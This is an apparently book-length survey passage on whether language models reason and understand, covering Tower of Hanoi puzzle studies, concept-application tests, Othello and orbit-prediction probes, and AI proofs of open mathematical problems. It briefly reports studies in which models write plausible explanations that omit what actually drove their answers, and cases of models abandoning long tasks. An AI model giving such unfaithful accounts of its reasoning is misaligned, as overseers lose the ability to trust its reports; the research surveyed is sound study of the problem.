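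At first, users got such text by asking for it. Developers then trained reasoning models to produce it unprompted. During training, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the text that led to correct answers becomes more likely. In the simplest version, only the final answer counts, so training can reward bad steps that end in a correct answer.

Through this history, "reasoning" came to mean producing text before the answer, a thin technical sense that LaCroix and colleagues criticize. They add that some later models have a "thinking" setting that makes them write more of this text. In this sense, a model reasons even if the text is nonsense. The Apple researchers wanted to know whether the steps were right.

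### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of a school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better, which suggested that the older problems had leaked into the training data. The researchers turned to four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and wrote a simulator for each to check every move:

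- *Tower of Hanoi*: move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- *Checker Jumping*: make red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- *River Crossing*: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. This is a relative of the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle that GPS could solve.
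- *Blocks World*: rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The experiments mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but close to the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were mostly far below the limit on output length. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and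 colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Puzzles that took more moves were not always harder. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it typically went wrong around the fourth move of a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The researchers suspected that the web has few worked examples of larger crossings.

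### A thousand moves without a mistake

To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the goal peg, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^*n* − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

The simulator rejected a solution if a single move broke the rules. If every move has the same chance *r* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless run is

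(1 − *r*)^(2^*n* − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 1% errors per move | 0.1% errors | 0.01% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right would do very well on most tests, but it would fail at ten disks more often than not and would almost certainly fail at 15. A steep fall in accuracy therefore does not prove that the solver stops reasoning beyond some puzzle size.

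But the formula doesn't fit the Apple results. An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it should roughly square the chance of success. A model that succeeds 80% of the time with seven disks should then succeed about 64% of the time with eight. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* puts Claude's accuracy at under 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it had got past move 100 with ten. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come equally late on average in both cases.

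*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes the steeper fall to errors that are not independent. At each step the model should use only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives slight weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up as the text grows, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% for a while before dropping sharply. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers and fitted most of the results on eight tasks.

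For the Tower of Hanoi, they told the models to find the disk to move by writing the move's number in binary and looking for the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with the rightmost 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. A good fit is only modest evidence for their explanation, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of decline. They got better evidence by changing a prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to label each digit with its place in the number, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. One would expect this if the models had been losing their place.

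Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models' reasoning had not failed, because the prompt gave the models the rule and they didn't have to "reason" at all. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out a given algorithm as part of reasoning, though an easier part than finding one. Both teams agree that the models make mistakes in long calculations, but they disagree about whether avoiding such mistakes is part of reasoning. In the process sense it is, because a system that often takes invalid steps does not reach its results in the right way. But someone who can't carry out a method reliably may still be good at finding one.

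### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, that the experiments could not "distinguish reasoning from typing". Each move takes about ten tokens, so the longest solution that fits within 64,000 tokens is the one for 12 disks. Lawsen conceded that the models' accuracy collapsed well before this limit, but pointed to output in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

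Lawsen also found that the study had wrongly counted unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models, since a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, while listing the moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

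In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, and defended the rest. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the model could run out of output space. In the river crossings, models mostly began to fail at three pairs, which is a solvable size. Because models normally pick each token partly at random, the researchers also tested whether chance caused the failures. With the randomness switched off, R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when it was on.

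They dismissed the program because standard code for these puzzles is probably in the training data. They argued that a student who uses software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam has not shown any understanding of integration, and cited Searle's Chinese room. Reciting a textbook program is indeed poor evidence that a model could have found the method, but it is good evidence that the models already had it. This weakens the study's most striking result, because a solver who knows the algorithm but makes mistakes carrying it out gains nothing from being told it again.

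Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and the algorithm didn't help there either. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is only to try each legal move in turn and back out of dead ends. That adds little to the rules, and following it by hand requires a long search.

### Later runs

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer was the obstacle by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and had software track the disks, block illegal moves and report the new position each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning modes,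 then failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution, often because they circled through the same positions. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

On river crossings, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across in a boat for four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble with boats for two, which the Apple team had used for three pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, so failure on it had been the hardest Apple result to excuse as a slip in a long calculation. That failure seems to have been a weakness of particular models.

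Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models fail because they abandon the task. They gave six models towers of up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models sort the failures. In some, the model stopped and wrote that the task was too long or complex, while in the rest it attempted the task and made mistakes.

| Model | Failures from abandoning the task |
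|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The Apple study relied mainly on the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, so Lawsen was largely right about them. Abandoned attempts would also help explain why the models wrote less near the point of collapse. In the four newer models, though, most failures were real mistakes. Igbinedion and colleagues also reduced the behaviour by more than half by training a model on successful attempts that contained no such complaints.

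In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a flawless solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The software threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and passed that answer on to the next request. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the whole run has a 99.9% chance of being flawless. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

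The result shows that a weak model can take the right step at any point in a very long solution if it doesn't have to reread everything it has written. It doesn't show that the model could plan, because although the model had to work out each new position itself, the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves. As with the ARC games, the score measures the model and its software together.

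All these runs used models from 2025. By late 2026, newer models were finishing unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median tester and writing long proofs of open problems. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of about a hundred steps.

### People who fail at eight disks

Marcus drew the boldest conclusion from the Apple study. If a billion-dollar system can't solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957, he wrote, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "seem truly remote". He also reported the best objection, that many people fail to solve the puzzle with eight disks too. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of computers, and that nobody should want an AGI that makes the arithmetic mistakes people make.

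This answer changes the standard. If AGI means roughly the range of human abilities, a failure that many people share is weak evidence that a system lacks it. Suppose half of general systems and 90% of non-general ones would fail at eight disks without tools. If the probability that a system is general starts at 10%, a failure lowers it to about 6%. By Marcus's own standard, a model that writes a correct program and runs it already has some of the combination he wants, although he doubted that models could do this reliably.

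Someone who loses track at move 90 can usually still explain the method, see the mistake when somebody points it out, and do better with pencil and paper. So a low score alone can't show that a person or a model doesn't reason, and it matters more how the solver fails and what helps. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple study's lead authors, similarly told Marcus that the team was arguing that, judging by the models' written thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent", not that models lack intelligence because they have limits.

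The models of 2025 had a mixed record by these criteria. They could state the method as a program, and repeated checking helped a great deal. But tracking the disks for them did not help. In the runs by Su and colleagues, the models also repeated the same loops of moves even though they had the full list of their earlier moves, where most people would notice the repetition.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

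Mirzadeh's argument relies on the text a model writes before its answer. The Apple team had searched Claude's text for candidate solutions. On easy puzzles the correct one often appeared early, and Claude then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles the correct one appeared late, and on hard puzzles it never appeared. This is evidence about how Claude reached its answers only if the text reflects the computation behind them, a property researchers call faithfulness.

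The steps a model writes out often don't reflect how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then leaned toward (A) on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Nwadike and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers shortened or reworded the written steps, or planted errors in them, and the answer often stayed the same.

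They object to some of these tests. A hint may influence the written steps without appearing in them, so an explanation can leave out a cause and still have helped produce the answer. People's explanations leave out causes too. Task length should also matter. A model can pick (A) without writing anything, but it can't work out 255 moves within the computation for one token, so it has to use what it has already written. Written steps are therefore better evidence of how a model works through a long puzzle than of how it answers a multiple-choice question.

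In their guide, Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the system has found so far. They ask researchers who claim that a model reasons to test two properties of the written steps separately. The steps are *valid* if each is correct and they fit together, and *faithful* if the model relied on them to reach its answer. A model can write valid steps without relying on them, or rely on steps that are wrong.

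The guide ranks a score for final answers as the weakest evidence. Printing the steps without testing them adds little. Checking each step, preferably by machine, gives stronger evidence, and the guide proposes two scores for this, the share of valid steps and the share of fully valid solutions. If one of the 255 moves in a solution is illegal, the first score is 99.6% and the second is zero. The Apple study's accuracy figures are of the second kind, which is one reason they fell so steeply.

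To test faithfulness, a researcher changes a step and sees whether the answer changes as it should. In the Tower of Hanoi, the researcher could alter the model's notes to put one disk on the wrong peg, then check whether the next moves start from that position. The guide also recommends measuring accuracy under several length limits, because a system that is really searching should stop early on easy problems and continue on hard ones. The Apple team checked the validity of each move, which few benchmarks do, but they treated the models' text as a record of the process without testing that assumption.

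Even a system that did well on all these measures would not show general intelligence. Hao Wang's 1958 program took only valid steps but could do nothing except logic, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the Tower of Hanoi from any position without a mistake.

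## Understanding as using a concept correctly: experiments on language models

The few lines of code that solve the Tower of Hanoi contain nothing about what a disk or a peg is. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language models likewise contain nothing about what any of their words refer to. Experimenters have since asked a narrower question, whether a model that can talk about a concept correctly can also use it in other ways.

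### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller distinguished form from meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to communicate. They defined a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction", so it receives only form. Rapaport adopts the same definition.

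They illustrated the problem with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with the sort of praise B usually gave. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. The argument behind the story is roughly this:

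1. Meaning relates linguistic forms to things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. Forms alone don't determine what they are related to.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning from its training data.

One reply is to reject the third step. People write about a structured world, and their writing reflects some of that structure. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that a simple linear formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude fairly well from a language model's internal activity as it processed the place's name. The model had learned something like a map from text. Bender and Koller could answer that a map is useless to someone who doesn't know what it represents.

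Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill objected to the first step in 2022. They argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts, so someone who knows how stamps relate to letters, post offices and payment knows much of what a stamp is. If so, a system with the right relations among its internal states has much of the meaning, whatever data it was trained on. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words must connect with things, but think that a model's words may already do so. Someone who knows only that Feynman was some physicist can still refer to Feynman, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. The text that models learn from belongs to such chains too. This is a good answer about reference, but it leaves open whether models understand their words, since the person in the example understands hardly anything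 about Feynman.

Bender and Koller also predicted that no system trained only on form could do sums such as "Three plus five equals". GPT-2, a 2019 language model, failed to complete that sum when they tried it, and it produced nothing useful in response to A's plea about the bear. But OpenAI's GPT-3, announced the same year as their paper, added two-digit numbers correctly every time in the company's tests after it was shown some worked examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about using sticks to fend off a bear.

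The prediction failed partly because the comparison with the octopus was unfair. The octopus had overheard two people chatting, while the models had read a large share of what people have published about bears. But Bender and Koller had also written that if one of the octopus's answers helped, it would be because A had read a meaning into it, as ELIZA's users did. This makes their conclusion independent of anything a model says. Like Searle's Chinese room, it is a claim about the world-involving sense of "understanding" that no conversation can test. The second step of the argument is also no longer true of most leading models. Developers now train them on images, on people's ratings and on problems whose answers a program checks, so they no longer fit the argument's definition of a language model.

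### Defining a haiku and recognizing one

Even if text can teach meaning, we need a way to tell whether a particular model has learned a particular concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) began *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why an exam can test a person's understanding with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Their explanation is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

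Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid, and they treat exactly one interpretation as correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly while holding a wrong interpretation. If a model can be wrong in ways that no person is, it may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the same sham villages that Winograd had in mind.

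Twenty poems can be sorted into haiku and non-haiku in 2^20, or about a million, ways. If people only use five of these, two or three questions may be enough to identify which one a person uses. If a model could use any of them, we would have to ask it about all 20 poems to find out which one it uses.

The study used a correct definition as the keystone. It covered 32 concepts, of which 12 were literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine came from game theory (such as Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and 11 were psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, in three tasks:

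- *Classification*: decide whether an example is a case of the concept.
- *Generation*: produce an example that also meets some added conditions.
- *Editing*: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, a case of the concept.

If the models had understood the concepts, their failure rates would have been close to zero on all three. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with a simple average over the seven models for each subject.

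| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall rate in the study | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report an error rate of 55% for classification, which is double the raw rate because they scaled it so that guessing would score 100%. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, says that the word doesn't rhyme. They call this combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give."

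They also had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same models in a separate query to classify them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did so in under 2%. A model with a wrong but consistent idea of a concept would not contradict itself, so GPT-4o's problem was at least partly that its idea of the concept was inconsistent.

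### Would people have done better?

The premise about people is the weak point. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study did not give the tasks to people. The post guesses that people would still fail less often than the models, and takes the results as some evidence that models generalize badly. It also objects to the doubling, but then halves the rates for all three tasks. Only the classification rates had been doubled, and the 40% for generation and editing is the share of wrong answers.

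Mancoridis and colleagues reply to part of this with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. They also tried a stricter keystone that required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that results improved only modestly. But in that analysis a model counted as understanding a concept only if it got ten further questions right, and a person who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

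Some of the tasks also measure things other than understanding. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated number. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could get this wrong without scratch paper. For the biases, the models had to agree with the majority of three psychologists about whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for example, naive cynicism, and experts can disagree about that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote acceptable examples of all the biases it was scored on, but disagreed with the psychologists' labels about 31% of the time. Perhaps it could write examples of the biases but not reliably recognize them, or perhaps the labels were doubtful. The failures on rhyme and syllables are harder to excuse, because anyone can check them.

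Nobody appears to have published a retest of the benchmark on the leading models of 2026, so its failure rates describe models that are well out of date. There is newer evidence of a similar gap in reasoning about what other people believe. In the SimpleToM benchmark, a shopper picks up a closed can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. A model may answer correctly that she doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model got 99.4% of the questions about mental states right but only 27.5% of those that required applying the answer. On a second benchmark the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions than on those about mental states.

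*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible causes of such a gap: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the relevant facts without connecting them to what it does. Prompts that lead a model through the other person's point of view improve its answers, which supports the second explanation. Models also make the opposite mistake and may attribute a false belief to a character whose belief is true if the story resembles a classic false-belief test. They seem to respond partly to the kind of question it looks like, which would cast doubt on a person's understanding in an exam.

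### A board inside the network

Researchers can also test understanding in the process sense by looking inside a model for a representation of the subject, instead of asking the model to use a concept. The early work used Othello, a board game in which players place tiles and flip their opponent's. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published an experiment with a small network trained to predict the next move in millions of games. Like the octopus, the network had only sequences to learn from, in this case lists of moves written as the names of squares. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board, but it almost always predicted a legal move.

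Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white, and it was right about 98% of the time. The first network might have contained this information without using it, so they altered its activity to flip a tile on the internal board. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that it used something like a board to choose moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that an even simpler probe worked if it classified tiles as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

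Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Someone who has a model of a subject uses it to learn new things about that subject quickly, so they tested how a network generalizes from very little data. They assigned each Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the network generalizes based on positions, it should give both sequences the same label, and it should not systematically give different positions the same label. They scored the network on each criterion, with 1 as a perfect score.

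A network trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on treating the same position alike and 0.62 on telling positions apart. A network with the same design that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on games had not given the network a tendency to rely on board positions. The likely reason is that trained networks kept track of only as much of the board as they needed for the next move. When Vafa and colleagues had these networks reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

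The same paper contains evidence on the other side. When the new task was saying which colour had more tiles, the network trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so what the first had learned was useful for a new question about the board. The Othello network therefore has a board in the sense that it can extract one and use it for legal moves, but it doesn't treat that board as the natural way to divide up the game.

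### Orbits without gravity

The physics experiment by Vafa and colleagues has a clearer standard of success. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force, which is proportional to

*m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

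Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, starting with our own solar system and giving it the true force at 1% of the points. This should have been enough for it to predict the other forces if it had already been using Newton's law, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong.

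Next they trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Three of the five didn't include distance. If the network had learned the law of gravity, the program would have found the same inverse-square law every time.

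For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law in all five samples. This comparison slightly favors the simple method, because the network had to infer each planet's mass from two sample forces that the researchers supplied for each system. It couldn't infer the mass from the orbit, which a planet's own mass barely affects. But the network also failed in the test on our solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter.

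They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most answers were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. This looks like another case of knowing a definition but failing to use it, though the evidence is limited because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces and the test covered only five solar systems.

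Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the order of the intervals only roughly, so a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network therefore couldn't measure distances accurately, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

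They gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. Given the last 100 positions, it learned Kepler's approach, and a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost exactly. When they gave it only the last two positions, the probe could read the force almost exactly instead. In Newton's mechanics, two positions a short time apart are enough to work out the next one.

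This is good evidence that the original failure does not show a limit on networks of this kind, but weaker evidence that the new network understands gravity. Without a force, a planet would carry on in a straight line, and the force bends its path. Any network that predicts the next position from the last two therefore has to calculate something close to the force. The researchers chose the limit of two because they already knew the physics. The network that saw more history made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone gave no incentive to find Newton's law. They also looked for the force with a probe, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network would use it on a new task. Nobody seems to have run that test on the improved network, or the full set of tests on a leading language model of 2026.

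### One understanding or several

Kepler's case suggests that understanding can be partial. He could predict where Mars would be and describe the shape of its orbit, but he couldn't calculate the force on it. It would be odd to say that he understood nothing about planets or that he understood them as Newton did.

The view that understanding is unified is old and has a practical basis. Teachers ask students to explain something because those who can explain it can usually also apply it, spot mistakes in it and say what would happen if something changed. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, trace this habit to the idea that all these abilities come from a single source in the mind. They argue that this idea works well enough for people but misleads us about language models. Inside a model, many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel, and their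 contributions add up to one answer. Queloz and Beckmann compare this to a jury that returns a single verdict even though some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner. The jury's members change every day and leave notes for the next group.

On this account, a model may answer correctly because several poor mechanisms happened to produce the same answer, or answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweighed a sound one. GPT-4o's poem is an example of the second case, since the model could identify the word as a non-rhyme but used it anyway. Nguyen makes the related point that people's understanding mostly progresses from beginner to expert in a predictable order, whereas a model may solve research problems in mathematics and also state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

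Queloz and Beckmann accept that human brains contain many mechanisms too, but reply that in people the abilities go together reliably enough for us to infer one from another. Supporting that claim requires data on how often the abilities go together in people, and the Potemkin study has no human baseline. Abelson complained in 1975 that people often can't connect abstract knowledge with a concrete case. The difference between people and models may therefore be smaller than the proposal suggests, and it may be shrinking, given how rarely o3-mini contradicted itself.

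Someone who believes in unified understanding can also object that the alternative uses the word too loosely. If every success counts as some understanding, no failure can show that a model lacks it. Queloz and Beckmann try to prevent this by requiring that the model has a sound mechanism, that it reliably uses the mechanism when it should, and that the mechanism controls the answer. The Othello network meets much of this standard for legal moves, because changing its internal board changed its predictions. The first orbit network does not meet the standard for gravity. A doctor deciding whether to trust a commercial model's diagnosis can't check any of this, and has to rely on researchers with access to the model's internals.

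*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) instead distinguishes functional understanding, which is roughly using information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied understanding of a person with experiences. Bender and Koller's argument is mainly about something like embodied understanding, while the experiments are about functional understanding. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests that functional understanding is several abilities rather than one. Networks could define concepts without applying them, track legal moves without fully tracking the board, and predict orbits without finding a force.

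This limits what either a high or a low test score can show about general intelligence. When a model explains Pareto optimality, we can't conclude that it will also recognize an example, as we might with a student, so each ability needs its own test. A model that fails to rhyme may still give a correct proof about Pareto optimality, so the failure is no reason to dismiss the proof.

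## Understanding as knowing why: AI proofs of open mathematical problems

A computer can confirm that a mathematical argument is correct even if no person has understood it. By December 2026 AI systems had settled dozens of questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, and nobody could explain how some of the proofs worked. This gave practical importance to an old distinction between knowing that something is true and understanding why.

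### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high school contest whose problems had known answers. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the released results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases.

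Three results from the autumn of 2026 are the best known. The first is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time (called blowup). A simpler equation shows how this could happen. If a speed starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, then at time *t* it is 1 / (1 − *t*). It reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5 and 10 at *t* = 0.9, and it has no finite value at *t* = 1. Fluids have a similar feedback, but friction works against it, and nobody knew whether friction always prevents blowup. In September OpenAI's system proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI heavily, announced a proof that it can happen without an outside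 force.

On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the number of primes below any given size with the points where a certain function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these points, apart from an easily described set, lie on a single line. If they do, the usual estimate of the number of primes is never far off. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000. The hypothesis gives a similar limit for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

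In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any four-dimensional space that can be stretched into a sphere without tearing can also be stretched into one without tearing or creasing. The model constructed a space that can be stretched into a sphere without tearing, but not without creasing.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the whole wave of results by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The annual rate had therefore risen at least seventyfold. The ranking measures attention rather than importance, and *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls counting solved problems from existing lists a crude metric. But no reasonable choice of list would explain an increase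 of that size.

djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though one is enough to refute a general claim and a machine can try a great many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people produced in the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was also about a fifth. The Poincaré result is a counterexample, but after constructing the space, the model also had to prove that no crease-free match with the ordinary sphere exists.

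### What a checked proof guarantees

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

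If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement in the file follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that it is the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose a programmer writes that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks correct, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The blog also reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

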